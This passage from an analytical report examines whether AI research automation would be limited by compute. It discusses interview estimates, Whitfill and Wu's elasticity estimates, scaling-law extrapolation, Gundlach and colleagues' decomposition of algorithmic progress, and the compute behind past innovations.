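Fewer bugs would help too, although the interviewees disagreed about what counts as a bug. Plain coding errors waste little time in large experiments because teams usually run the code at a small scale first. On a broader definition, a bug can also be a confused question that researchers recognise as misguided only when they see the results. One interviewee thought avoiding those would bring a significant gain. Better priorities might also help, for example by moving idle chips to the team that needs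 them most, but one interviewee thought companies already allocate chips very efficiently.

The individual guesses vary enormously. The table's savings columns mostly show how much faster the experimental part of a project would go, and the last column shows the overall pace of AI progress.

| Researcher | No bugs | Better-designed experiments | Smaller tests | Better priorities | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
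| 1 | 1.3× | 1.15× | 1.05× | 1.2× | 1.5 to 3× |
| 2 | 1.5 to 2× | less than for bugs | more than for bugs | about as much as for bugs | 3.3× |
| 3 | 2 to 5× | 2 to 4× | 10× | 10 to 100× | 20× |
| 4 | 2 to 5× | 2 to 5× | "massively" faster | little effect | 2.5 to 10× |
| 5 | 1.05× | 1.1 to 1.15× | 1.15 to 1.2× | 1.05× | 3 to 10× |

Five people from the interviewers' own professional networks cannot settle a disagreement this wide. Multiplying the separate savings also overstates their combined effect. Kokotajlo and Lifland did this for each interviewee and got an average of about 14, while the interviewees' direct answers about overall pace averaged about 5. When they multiplied their own list of savings for AIs as good as the best human researchers, they got 417, which they rejected as too high and replaced with 25. One reason may be that savings overlap, since stopping a run early saves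 much less if the team has already replaced a large run with a small one.

Some of these savings come from engineering. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute much of the debugging and monitoring to AI that can only code, with people still choosing the experiments.

One interviewee thought that competent researchers already choose experiments nearly as well as anyone could, because random variation in results caps how skilled anyone can be at choosing and past experiments offer limited guidance about what to try next. Another thought that the value of experiments probably follows a power law, with a few worth far more than all the rest. Choosing well would then matter much more than in the example of the fifty proposals, where every useful change has the same value.

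Kokotajlo and Lifland strongly agree with the second interviewee. They think AI could eventually be at least 1,000 times better than the best humans at selecting experiments, because they see no sharp diminishing returns near the top of the human range. In the example of choosing ten tests from fifty proposals, a random choice includes any given proposal a fifth of the time, so a perfect choice is worth at most five times as much. For it to be worth 1,000 times as much, there would have to be at least 10,000 proposals, with nearly all the value in the best ten. An AI could easily write that many, but it is much less clear that ten of them would be that much better than the rest, or that the AI could recognise those ten without running the tests.

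### A shortage of ideas, and laboratories with fewer chips

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, thinks the field is short of ideas. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he described the years from about 2020 as an age of scaling, when companies could rely on a known recipe and more compute. In his view, everyone came to do much the same thing, and the field ended up with more companies than ideas. He expects progress to depend on research again.

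He also argued that researchers don't need the most compute to show that an idea is good. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system he helped build, used two chips. The experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, used no more than 64. He accepted that more compute helps a company build the best system, especially when its rivals use the same approach.

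Both examples are famous successes, and many other small experiments from those years produced nothing useful. The leading models were also small then, so a test on a few chips was close to full size. Sutskever has a stake in the argument too, because his company has fewer chips than the largest developers. His complaint is mainly about which problems researchers choose. A company could be excellent at choosing among fifty changes to a recipe that is itself wrong.

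Chinese developers are a more recent example of research with fewer chips. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* puts them about four months behind the leaders on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. It also puts China's share of the world's AI compute at around 12 percent, though this is a guess. If chip supply grows 3.3-fold a year, China now has as many chips as the rest of the world had about 20 months ago. Chinese developers therefore seem much closer to the leaders in capability than in compute.

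The comparison is rough. The update suggests that the index understates the gap, since a four-month lag would imply that China now has an equivalent of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the update describes as doubtful. The 12 percent is also a national figure, and in both China and the United States several companies share the chips.

Such a small lag would be hard to explain by taste alone. If compute were the only limit on throughput, with the diminishing returns that the AI Futures Model assumes, China's chips would give about 27 percent as much throughput as the rest of the world's chips. To keep up, Chinese researchers would need about 3.7 times the taste of their rivals, which is as large as the gap the model assumes between a median researcher and a one-in-a-thousand researcher.

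A more likely explanation is that followers need fewer experiments than leaders, though the spending figures for MiniMax and Z.ai do not settle whether this is true. If the leader tests fifty changes and the follower learns which ten worked best, from published papers or from researchers who change jobs, the follower can test just those ten and appear to have perfect taste. The Chinese example shows how much compute a developer can save by knowing what works, but not that good judgement can discover this without the experiments. A company that led the field with few chips would be much better evidence of that.

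### If taste comes from experiments, does it depend on compute?

Sourbut's account contains a serious objection to treating taste as a separate input. If researchers learn taste from experiments, those at a company with more chips also get more practice, so the company's advantage in taste may result from its advantage in compute. Even the high salaries of top researchers may partly pay for what they learned from experiments on their former employers' chips.

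A simple equation shows when this matters. Let K be a company's taste and X the number of experiments it runs each month. Each experiment adds an amount s to its taste, and a fraction δ of its taste goes out of date each month:

monthly change in K = sX − δK

Taste stops changing when the gains equal the losses, which happens at K = sX/δ. If δ is fixed, a company that runs half as many experiments eventually has half as much taste. Since new insight depends on taste multiplied by experiments, the company ends up with a quarter of the insight. Compute would then be the more basic constraint, even if a company with better taste always did better over a few months.

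But δ is unlikely to be fixed, because taste goes out of date faster when the field moves faster. Suppose one company is the whole field, which moves at a speed proportional to KX. Then δ equals dKX for some constant d, and gains equal losses when sX = dK²X. The number of experiments cancels out, leaving K = √(s/d), because researchers learn more when they run more experiments, but their old lessons also become obsolete sooner. Taste then depends only on how much researchers learn from each experiment and how well their lessons carry over to new models.

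A small company in a larger field is worse off. Its taste goes out of date as its rivals make progress, however many experiments it runs itself, so it depends heavily on learning from their experiments. If the leaders keep their results secret, the objection applies to it almost in full.

The best reply is that AI might learn taste from experiments that have already been run. One of Forethought's interviewees suggested that AI models could review the entire research literature, which no person can. Inside a company, they could also read the records of unpublished failed runs. Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest training AI to predict an experiment's result before it runs, or to pick the most promising breakthroughs from the six months after its training data ends. This training takes compute, but many of the experiments it would draw on have already been run. But research often has no clear right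 answer to train on. Unlike a benchmark score, which is easy to check, the importance of a new line of work may not be clear for years.

Past results also become less useful over time. Sourbut expects an AI to get a one-time gain from absorbing every textbook and expert interview, after which its taste would go out of date as human researchers' taste does. To stay ahead, it would have to learn more than people do from each new experiment, or draw lessons that remain useful for longer. He regards how quickly taste goes out of date as one of the main unknowns, and the rate may well differ between parts of AI research.

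## Whether more thinking can replace compute: the estimates

How far extra thinking can make up for a lack of compute depends largely on σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Until 2025, people arguing about AI research had to borrow a value from other industries. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, then made what they call a first estimate for leading AI companies. They found that labour and compute were strong substitutes when they measured compute in calculations, but that labour could hardly replace compute at all when they measured it in experiments that grow with the largest models.

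### Reading σ from prices

No company has ever multiplied its researchers by a thousand overnight. But compute has become much cheaper relative to wages, and the way companies responded should show how readily they can swap one for the other. For a company that buys the cheapest mix of inputs, the equation for the pace of research implies:

ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose the price of compute falls tenfold relative to wages. The company will use 100 times as much compute per employee if σ is 2, ten times as much if σ is 1, and about three times as much if σ is 0.5. If σ is 0, compute per employee won't change, because each employee needs a fixed amount whatever the price. On a chart with logarithmic axes, σ is the slope of the line that relates compute per employee to w/r.

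Whitfill and Wu collected yearly data on OpenAI (2016 to 2024), DeepMind (2014 to 2024), Anthropic (2022 to 2024) and the Chinese developer DeepSeek (2023 and 2024). That makes 25 observations, although the regressions use 27. Headcounts came from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers and engineers from other staff. They based the price of compute on the hourly rent of the chips each company was probably using, adjusted for the chips' speed.

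Wages required more guesswork. DeepMind's accounts give total staff costs for 2014 to 2023, and OpenAI's cover 2016 to 2018, when it was a non-profit. Whitfill and Wu divided these costs by headcount. They filled the gaps from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports, assuming that salary makes up 40 percent of total pay.

Some of these shortcuts are harmless if the error stays the same every year. If researchers always made up 60 percent of staff, for instance, using total headcount would move the line up or down without changing its slope. But OpenAI turned from a research laboratory into a company with a mass-market product during these years, so its mix of staff probably changed.

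Research compute is the weakest series. Whitfill and Wu started with Epoch AI's estimates of the compute used to train each company's notable models. They then took a ratio from a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied it to every company in every year. Epoch AI itself estimates that OpenAI's experiments and other development used about nine times as much compute that year as its final training runs. Again, a constant error would not affect σ, but the ratio may well have changed over time. At the Allen Institute, the ratio of development compute to final-run compute rose from about 1 in one accounting to 4.6 in the next.

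### Why the definition of compute reverses the answer

When compute is measured in calculations, the estimate of σ is 2.58. The range within two standard errors is 1.3 to 3.9, all above 1. Whitfill and Wu report two sets of standard errors, and this range uses the larger set, which comes from simulations of noise in the data.

The other version counts the experiments a company can afford to run at close to the size of the largest training runs, so the regression also controls for training compute. Its estimate of σ is −0.10, with a range of −0.9 to 0.7. A negative σ makes no economic sense, so the estimate is most naturally read as a value near zero, which would mean that extra researchers are almost useless without extra experiments.

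A hypothetical company shows how the same history can give both answers. It starts with 10 researchers who cost $200,000 each, and it runs 20 tests a year at $50,000 each. Each test uses 1 percent of the compute needed to train its largest model. Ten years later, wages have not changed and a calculation costs a tenth as much, but the company's largest model takes 1,000 times as many calculations to train. A 1 percent test therefore costs 100 times as much, or $5 million. The company now has 100 researchers and still runs 20 tests a year.

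Compute became ten times cheaper per calculation, and the company ran 100 times as many calculations per researcher, which gives a σ of 2. Compute also became 100 times more expensive per test, yet the number of tests per researcher fell only tenfold, which gives a σ of 0.5. By either measure, the company's spending on compute rose from half its payroll to five times as much as its payroll. A company that spends a growing share of its budget on something that is getting cheaper is using it to replace other inputs, but if the thing is getting more expensive, the growing share suggests that the company can't do without it.

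Most of Whitfill and Wu's checks reverse neither answer. The standard errors in the table (in brackets) account for noise in the data, except in the last row.

| Sample or method | σ, counting calculations | σ, counting frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
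| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as an instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Two of the checks weaken the case for strong substitutes. With only data from 2020 onwards, the range for σ is about 0.2 to 2.8, which no longer rules out complements. With the other calculation of compute prices, σ falls from above 1 to 0.89, though Whitfill and Wu call this qualitatively similar to the main result.

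If both inputs in the equation are equally important today and a company gets a thousand times as much labour but no more chips, research goes about 330 times faster at σ = 2.58. At σ = 0.89, it can never go more than about 330 times faster, however much labour the company adds. The limit is about 5 times at σ = 0.7, the top of the range for frontier experiments, and at zero the extra labour achieves nothing. Davidson's preferred values of ρ, from −0.2 to 0, correspond to a σ between 0.83 and 1, a range that includes 0.89 but neither main estimate.

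Whitfill and Wu use σ to work out when AI research could set off explosive growth in algorithm quality with a fixed stock of chips. This can happen if σ is above 1 and research has high enough returns. If σ is below 1, it happens only if each discovery makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. If discoveries did get easier in this way, human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. Their condition leaves out Davidson's point that more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more experiments.

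A σ near zero would not make an adviser useless. Whitfill and Wu define the number of frontier experiments as:

E = x × (research compute / training compute)

The factor x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full one, x is 1,000. The estimates treat x as constant because they concern the number of researchers, not their skill. An adviser that could learn as much from runs a tenth of the size would raise x tenfold, which is worth as much as ten times the research compute. So even if hiring more researchers of the same skill achieved nothing, better experimental taste could still speed up research.

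### What the data can't separate

Setting research compute at a third of training compute weakens the frontier-experiments estimate the most. It means every company could run the same number of full-size experiments every year, a third of one before any extrapolation. Whitfill and Wu admit that this estimate could be "badly wrong" if the ratio has changed a lot.

It also means that once the regression holds training compute fixed, research compute is fixed too, so compute per employee can vary only with the number of employees. The estimate near zero therefore shows only that, at a given level of training compute, companies did not employ fewer people when wages rose relative to compute prices. Perhaps they needed a certain number of people for each experiment, or were hiring as fast as they could to build products.

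In a forum version of the study, Whitfill and Wu said they would choose the frontier-experiments version if they had to pick one. They reasoned that if raw compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression should not change the estimate, yet it drops from 2.58 to −0.10. This test is weaker than it sounds because research compute in these data is training compute divided by three, so the added variable already contains much of what the regression is supposed to explain. The published paper is more neutral and notes that the raw-compute version has relatively better data.

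The raw-compute estimate has its own problem, because the regression can attribute increases in compute per employee to cheaper compute when they had other causes. Between 2014 and 2024, researchers found that larger models worked better and investors provided far more money, and both would have raised compute per employee even if prices had stayed the same. Whitfill and Wu give the example of researchers becoming more productive, which may raise their wages and also lead them to use more chips, without either input replacing the other.

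Economists often deal with this by using an instrument, something that changes the price but has no other effect on the outcome. Whitfill and Wu used general wages for skilled workers where each company is based, and the results barely changed. But the instrument is slightly weak for frontier experiments. Its F-statistic is 9.88, and economists usually want at least 10. Local wages may also have risen steadily alongside everything else in the AI industry. If so, the instrument can't separate the effect of prices from the general boom.

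The method also assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of researchers and chips. A commenter on the forum version doubted this, guessing that doubling Anthropic's researchers would raise its output 1.5-fold and doubling its chips only 1.18-fold, although the company spends more on chips. If that guess is right, Anthropic is far from the cheapest mix. Possible reasons include the difficulty of absorbing new staff quickly and investment deals that supply chips on special terms, neither of which is reflected in the average wage or the rental price of a chip.

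With only four companies, even the standard errors are doubtful, since the usual way of calculating them for grouped data works best with many groups. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They single out the question of whether the need for experiment compute rises with training compute. The two versions differ on this question, and better wage data would not settle it.

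### Are the two inputs in balance today?

The height of the ceiling also depends on how scarce each input is now, which the weight *a* represents, so a reliable estimate of σ would not be enough to determine it. In his note for Forethought, Davidson set *a* at 0.5, giving the two inputs equal weight. A commenter objected that such a balance would be an astonishing coincidence when compute had grown so much faster than labour.

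The estimated speed-up from unlimited labour depends heavily on when compute and labour are assumed to be balanced. If they are balanced today, then with ρ = −0.4, the value Epoch AI borrowed from manufacturing, unlimited labour would speed up research at most 5.7-fold. But suppose that over the past thirteen years compute grew 100-million-fold and labour 1,000-fold, in line with the commenter's figures. Compute must then have been extremely scarce thirteen years ago, and the equation implies that unlimited labour would have sped up research by only about 2.5 percent at the time, which is hard to believe. If the inputs were instead balanced thirteen years ago, labour must be extremely scarce today, and unlimited labour would now speed up research about 100,000-fold.

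The commenter made the same point by imagining a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who has average ability and thinks at a tenth of normal speed. If Bob assumed that his inputs were balanced, he would conclude that billions of superintelligent colleagues could make progress only a few times faster. Real companies with ordinary staff already exceed Bob's predicted speedup by a wide margin.

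Davidson replied that the weight is not arbitrary, because high salaries and requests for more chips show that both inputs are valuable now. Setting *a* at 0.5 would be wrong in Bob's world, because Bob can't use the chips he has and his employer would see no reason to buy more. Another commenter objected that salaries weren't that high, though a later one noted that, at Meta at least, salaries had come within a factor of ten of compute spending. Davidson's argument is a reasonable defence of a rough balance today, but it doesn't explain why labour would have been nearly worthless thirteen years ago. Davidson accepted that, for the simple version of the equation, the objection pushes ρ above −0.2.

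He thought the equation could still hold if it used the number of near-frontier experiments. He guessed that research labour grew about 100-fold over the past decade, but only tenfold after adjusting for lower average quality and duplicated work, while the number of these experiments stayed flat or fell slightly. If ρ is −0.4, the number of experiments stayed flat, and labour and experiments matter equally today, the elasticity of progress with respect to labour would have fallen from about 0.7 to 0.5 over the decade, which is much easier to believe.

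Another reply, apparently from Whitfill or Wu, was that growth in quantities proves little without prices. Compute also became far cheaper relative to labour, so companies would have bought more of it per researcher unless the two were perfect complements. This is correct, but it isn't enough to defend the simple equation, because Whitfill and Wu's own σ of 2.58 means that compute per employee rose by much more than its relative price fell. The balance objection and the regressions therefore both suggest that strong complementarity fits the history badly if compute means calculations, but can fit if it means experiments near the frontier.

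The commenter also imagined a company with OpenAI's chips whose researchers think ten times more slowly, and whose best researcher is only as good as OpenAI's median employee. The commenter expected this company to progress perhaps ten times more slowly. If so, it would be odd for the benefits of faster and better thinking to stop exactly at the level of OpenAI's current staff.

Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against the version with near-frontier experiments. Davidson also doubted a defender's possible reply that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, because the company could still run automated searches over many model designs. The argument rests on intuition, since nobody has observed such a company, but it avoids the main gap in the regressions, which treat every employee as equally skilled.

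The commenter suggested that the ceiling could still be low if more compute always helped, but better or more numerous researchers multiplied its effect only up to some limit. Beyond that limit, nobody could design a better experiment or learn anything from a smaller one. Bob's slow progress would then be compatible with a modest ceiling today. The commenter found it strange that, on this view, extra labour would eventually be worth nothing if compute and labour kept growing together. Davidson did not find this so strange, but he doubted that the limit would matter before research was ten times faster.

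### Tests that could measure σ directly

A randomised trial would avoid the problem with prices. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give teams random amounts of research labour and experiment compute. Some teams might get extra staff, others extra chips, and others both. A boom that raised wages and chip purchases together could then not explain differences in the teams' results. Whitfill and Wu say they plan randomised trials to measure σ. The main obstacle is cost, because each team would need months of skilled work and enough chips for realistic research.

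Using AI agents would be cheaper than hiring more people. A company could vary how many agents work on a problem and how many chips they have for experiments. The trial would also be closer to the situation forecasters care about, in which AI supplies most of the labour. But the result would depend on the agents' skill. If they all make similar mistakes, adding more of them will achieve little, and σ will look low even if better researchers could have used the same chips well. The agents' own thinking also uses compute, which the trial would have to count separately.

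The easiest approach would be to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, with twice the compute, and with both doubled. In the simple equation, these three answers are enough to calculate how important each input is, how easily one replaces the other, and how quickly returns diminish when both grow. Kokotajlo and Lifland's questions about ten times as much compute covered only the compute side of this comparison.

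Small errors in the answers would make a large difference, though. If the inputs are balanced and doubling both doubles the pace of research, doubling only the researchers would speed up research by 41 percent at σ = 1 and by 38 percent at σ = 0.71. No manager can guess that precisely, yet the speed-up has a ceiling of about 6 times at σ = 0.71 and no ceiling at σ = 1. The survey could still help distinguish between the two results from Whitfill and Wu, since the speed-up would be 47 percent at σ = 2.58 and zero at σ = 0. A question about having 100 times as many researchers would better separate σ = 1 from σ = 0.71, with speed-ups of 10 and 3.9 times, but managers have no experience of such a large increase.

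Randomised trials would face a similar difficulty. A company might give some teams four times the usual staff, but probably not a thousand times. A trial lasting a few months would also miss any gains from reorganising research around abundant labour.

Whitfill and Anson Ho had also proposed experiments in 2025. One would give researchers random compute budgets and compare how many useful improvements they find. Others would isolate how much past software progress came from better data, and test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually do, Whitfill and Wu's raw-compute version becomes more believable. Ho and Whitfill also suggested checking, without an experiment, whether software progress comes mostly from the organisations with the most compute or repeatedly from the same researchers. The second pattern would favour taste, although researchers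 with a good record also tend to get more chips.

They did not expect experiments to settle everything, because finding out whether an improvement holds at the size of the largest models requires a training run of that size, and very few organisations have the chips for one.

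## Whether small experiments can stand in for large ones

Full-size tests would matter much less if researchers could learn the same things from small models. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, needs about a hundredth of the compute, so a team that can rely on such models can test about a hundred ideas with the compute needed for one full-size test. If results often change with size, each generation of models will need larger tests, and researchers with good judgement will learn much less from a fixed number of chips.

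### How developers extrapolate

Developers extrapolate with scaling laws, equations that relate a model's loss to the compute used to train it. A team trains a series of small models of increasing size and fits a curve to the results:

loss = E + B × C^(−α)

C is training compute, E is the loss that even a perfect model would have because text is partly unpredictable, and B and α are fitted constants. On a chart with logarithmic axes, the avoidable loss (everything above E) falls in a straight line as compute increases, and the team extends that line to the size it wants to train.

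To compare two recipes, the team needs a line for each. If the lines are parallel, a change that halves the compute needed in a small model also halves it in a large one, so one small test is enough. If the slopes differ, the gain depends on size. Suppose that in a small test the current recipe has an avoidable loss of 1.00 and a new recipe has 1.05. Most teams would drop the new one. But if each tenfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable loss by 15 percent under the current recipe and 18 percent under the new one, the new recipe is ahead once compute has grown a hundredfold. After a millionfold increase, its avoidable loss is 15 percent lower than the current recipe's.

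A method that looks worse in small runs might still do better in large ones if its performance improves faster with scale. A team can check this by running small experiments at several sizes, but the difference in slope is small, and random variation between runs easily hides it. Choosing which apparent failures deserve the extra tests takes experimental taste.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* contrasts two methods. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range, sped up training in the small networks of 2016 and is still widely used. Multi-query attention, which saves memory, seemed to offer little in 2019, when researchers tried it mainly on models small enough to have memory to spare. It became important as models grew. Other methods help less as models grow. The SmolLM3 team found this with Muon. Forethought's *Notes on Implications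 of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites research in which filtering the training data helped when compute was scarce but was not worth doing when compute was plentiful.

### How much past progress depended on scale

Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained old and new designs side by side to find out where that gain came from.

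They first changed one component at a time in a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters and measured how much compute it needed to reach a fixed loss.

| Change | Gain in compute efficiency |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of SGD, an older optimiser | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
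| SwiGLU instead of GeLU, two functions applied inside the network | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation | 1.09× |
| Newer schedules for the size of each training step | under 1.05× |

These gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate results predicted that reversing four kinds of change together would reduce efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but when the team reversed them, it fell by a factor of only 1.33. A developer who multiplies the results of separate tests will therefore overestimate the combined gain, even if model size stays the same.

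To measure the effect of size, the team then trained models with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters in three designs: a modern Transformer, a Transformer with components from around 2017, and an LSTM, the type of network that Transformers replaced. Each tenfold increase in compute cut the avoidable loss by 19.3 percent for the modern Transformer, 18.5 percent for the older one and 14.3 percent for the LSTM. The switch from LSTMs to Transformers therefore changed how quickly loss fell with compute, while the newer components hardly did. An LSTM needs about a 24-fold increase in compute to get the same percentage cut in avoidable loss that a modern Transformer gets from a tenfold increase.

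The Transformer was 7.9 times more efficient at one level of loss and 29 times at a lower one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this to 77 times at the compute levels of 2017. Extended in the other direction, their fitted lines cross at around 10^13 calculations, so a small enough test might have favoured the LSTM. (They fitted the lines only to results above 10^16, so the exact crossing point means little.)

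The other large gain came from correcting an extrapolation. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues used small runs to work out how developers should divide extra compute between a larger model and more training text. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the compute should make the model about 29 times as large and use 3.5 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow about equally, roughly tenfold each, a rule that became known as Chinchilla scaling. A formula from Gundlach and colleagues implies that the two rules do almost equally well at 10^19 calculations, but that a developer who follows Kaplan's rule uses 3.7 times as much compute as necessary at 1.3 × 10^22, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and about 18 times as much at 10^24.

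Later researchers traced Kaplan's error partly to the small size of the models. They also blamed the fixed-length warm-up at the start of each run and the way Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. A better design might therefore have avoided some of the error without larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of about 3,360-fold by 2023. The switch to Transformers contributed 352-fold, Chinchilla scaling 3.7-fold and everything else 2.6-fold. The first two depend on scale, and they make up 88 percent of the total when measured in logarithms, which suit gains that multiply. For someone who used only 10^16 calculations throughout, better algorithms might have brought only a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold the team expects from ten years of better hardware.

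Forethought uses figures from an earlier version of the study, which extrapolated to 2025 compute levels. In that version, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold along the historical path of rising compute, doubling about every 7 months, and 155-fold at a constant 10^18 calculations, doubling about every 13 months. Even the slower gain came almost entirely from the switch to Transformers.

### How far to trust the result

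Gundlach's team drew conclusions about large models from very small ones, and the final experiments took three days on eight chips. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho objects to extrapolating across five orders of magnitude, because the effect of scale may differ at larger scales. The totals are also sensitive to the measured slopes. If the gap between the two slopes is 25 percent larger or smaller, and the loss at 10^16 calculations stays at its measured value, the gain by 2023 could be as low as 485-fold or as high as about 36,000-fold. The two changes that depend on scale still account for most of the gain in each case.

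Tuning could also matter. Researchers long thought SGD was much worse than Adam for Transformers, until better settings closed most of the gap. Nobody has put comparable effort into scaling LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues accept that better settings might improve the LSTMs' slope.

Other omissions suggest that scale matters more than the study implies. For mixture-of-experts models, in which each piece of text passes through only part of the network, the team assumed a constant twofold gain taken from other papers. Forethought cites one estimate of a 7-fold gain at 10^22 calculations and another of 20-fold at 10^20. The estimates differ on the size of the gain, but in both it grows with compute.

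Ho's main alternative explanation is better training data, which Gundlach's team did not test. He points out that models improved over the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little, and methods that help only as training runs grow can't easily explain that. Gundlach's team also did not study reinforcement learning, which may depend on scale too, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reward it. Forethought thinks this dependence is likely but found no clean measurement of it.

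### A model in which better algorithms stall

Economic models usually treat algorithms and training compute as multipliers of each other:

C = A × T

Here C is the capability of an AI model, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Cunningham and colleagues think that Gundlach's results conclusively rule this out, which seems too strong for an extrapolation of this length. As an extreme alternative, they propose:

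C = min(A, T) × T

The term min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. The units in this table are arbitrary.

| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 200,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

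With T fixed at 100, better algorithms raise capability only until A also reaches 100. After that, capability stays at T², or 10,000. A developer with A at 1,000 and T at 100 can't fully use its algorithms, so doubling its training compute quadruples capability.

Researchers usually estimate A by dividing capability by training compute. In the model, this estimate rises from 100 to 1,000 between the third and last rows, even though nobody improves the algorithms. The increase would look like tenfold software progress, and a forecaster might wrongly expect it to continue after the supply of chips stopped growing.

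Finding better algorithms with fewer experiments would ease this shortage of training compute only indirectly, by freeing chips for the final run. If final runs take a tenth of a company's research compute, as Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2024, moving the rest into the final run would raise T tenfold and the ceiling a hundredfold. The real gain would be smaller, because no company could stop experimenting altogether.

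Cunningham and colleagues also offer a reply to their own model, which is that developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because they were scaling up. Developers that expected ever more chips had little reason to look for methods that get the most out of small runs, and those with few chips could not have tested methods that need large runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, human or AI researchers might turn to methods that suit the compute they have. Academic laboratories already do this to some extent.

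One of their own figures supports the reply. The training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs played no part. Cunningham and colleagues credit algorithmic progress, though faster chips also shorten training, and some of the methods may have come from work on much larger models. Still, such a large fall is hard to reconcile with the idea that progress at a fixed, modest scale is nearly exhausted.

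Forethought thinks scale dependence could mean either slower or faster progress on a fixed stock of chips. Past progress at constant compute was slower than people believed, so future progress may be slower too. But larger models may open up new kinds of improvement, so a company whose chip stock stopped growing at a much higher level than today's might find many improvements that nobody can see now.

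With more compute, researchers also need less taste. By Forethought's reasoning, if nobody had invented the Transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would clearly beat an LSTM, perhaps by 100-fold rather than the 1,000-fold of a well-built one. Researchers with few chips would have to recognise such a method while its advantage was still small.

### What past innovations needed

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used in pretraining two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and their immediate predecessors. Where the paper that introduced an innovation gave enough detail, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in that paper. He also recorded the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips for only a short time.

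Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no compute. Most of these do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers do not need a long training run to show that the resulting model is just as good. A developer limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, could have made about half the innovations. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used 4 × 10^19 calculations, about a 300th of a notable model's training compute in 2023. The Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but its inventors could already see it in experiments of that size.

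Barnett concludes that legal limits on compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. He adds that the limits might push researchers towards methods that need less compute, much as Cunningham and colleagues suggest.

The recent entries in his catalogue are less encouraging for small experiments. All eight innovations from 2024 took more compute than GPT-2, and seven took at least 30 times as much. Among innovations that needed substantial compute, the amount grew 2.53-fold a year. Chip performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper compute alone does not explain the growth. But researchers may have run larger experiments because they had the chips, even if smaller ones would have worked.

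Even this growth is slower than the growth in training compute for notable models, which Gundlach and colleagues estimate at 4.1-fold a year. If both trends lasted five years, the experiments behind a new method would use about 100 times as much compute, and the training runs about 1,150 times as much. This pattern falls between the case where small tests of a fixed size are enough and Whitfill and Wu's second version, where useful tests grow in step with the largest models.

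Barnett's totals exclude failed ideas, early trials that never reached a paper, and most of the later work that showed a method still helped in larger models. They also exclude methods that closed developers use only in their own models, which may have come from much larger experiments. He therefore treats the totals as a lower bound on the compute researchers used. The amount they needed could be lower, since many experiments could have been run with less. For the question of taste, the missing failures matter most. The recorded successes show that someone who already knew which ideas would work could have demonstrated many of them with little compute, but without the failures we can't tell how many equally promising small results came to nothing.

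### Waiting for results

Large experiments also take time, and more chips do not always shorten the wait. A developer can spread the calculations for one update of a model's parameters over many chips, but only up to a point, and it must run the updates in sequence because each starts from the result of the previous one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Trammell (2026) calls this the serial depth of experiments. More chips let a developer run more experiments at the same time, but shortening each one takes better technology, such as faster chips.

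The same problem arises between experiments when one result determines what to try next. Suppose a recipe involves eight decisions with five options each, and the best option depends on the decisions before it. A team that tests all five options for one decision at once, then moves to the next, needs 40 runs over eight rounds, or 80 days if each run takes ten days. To finish in one round, it would have to test every combination, which would take 5^8 = 390,625 runs.

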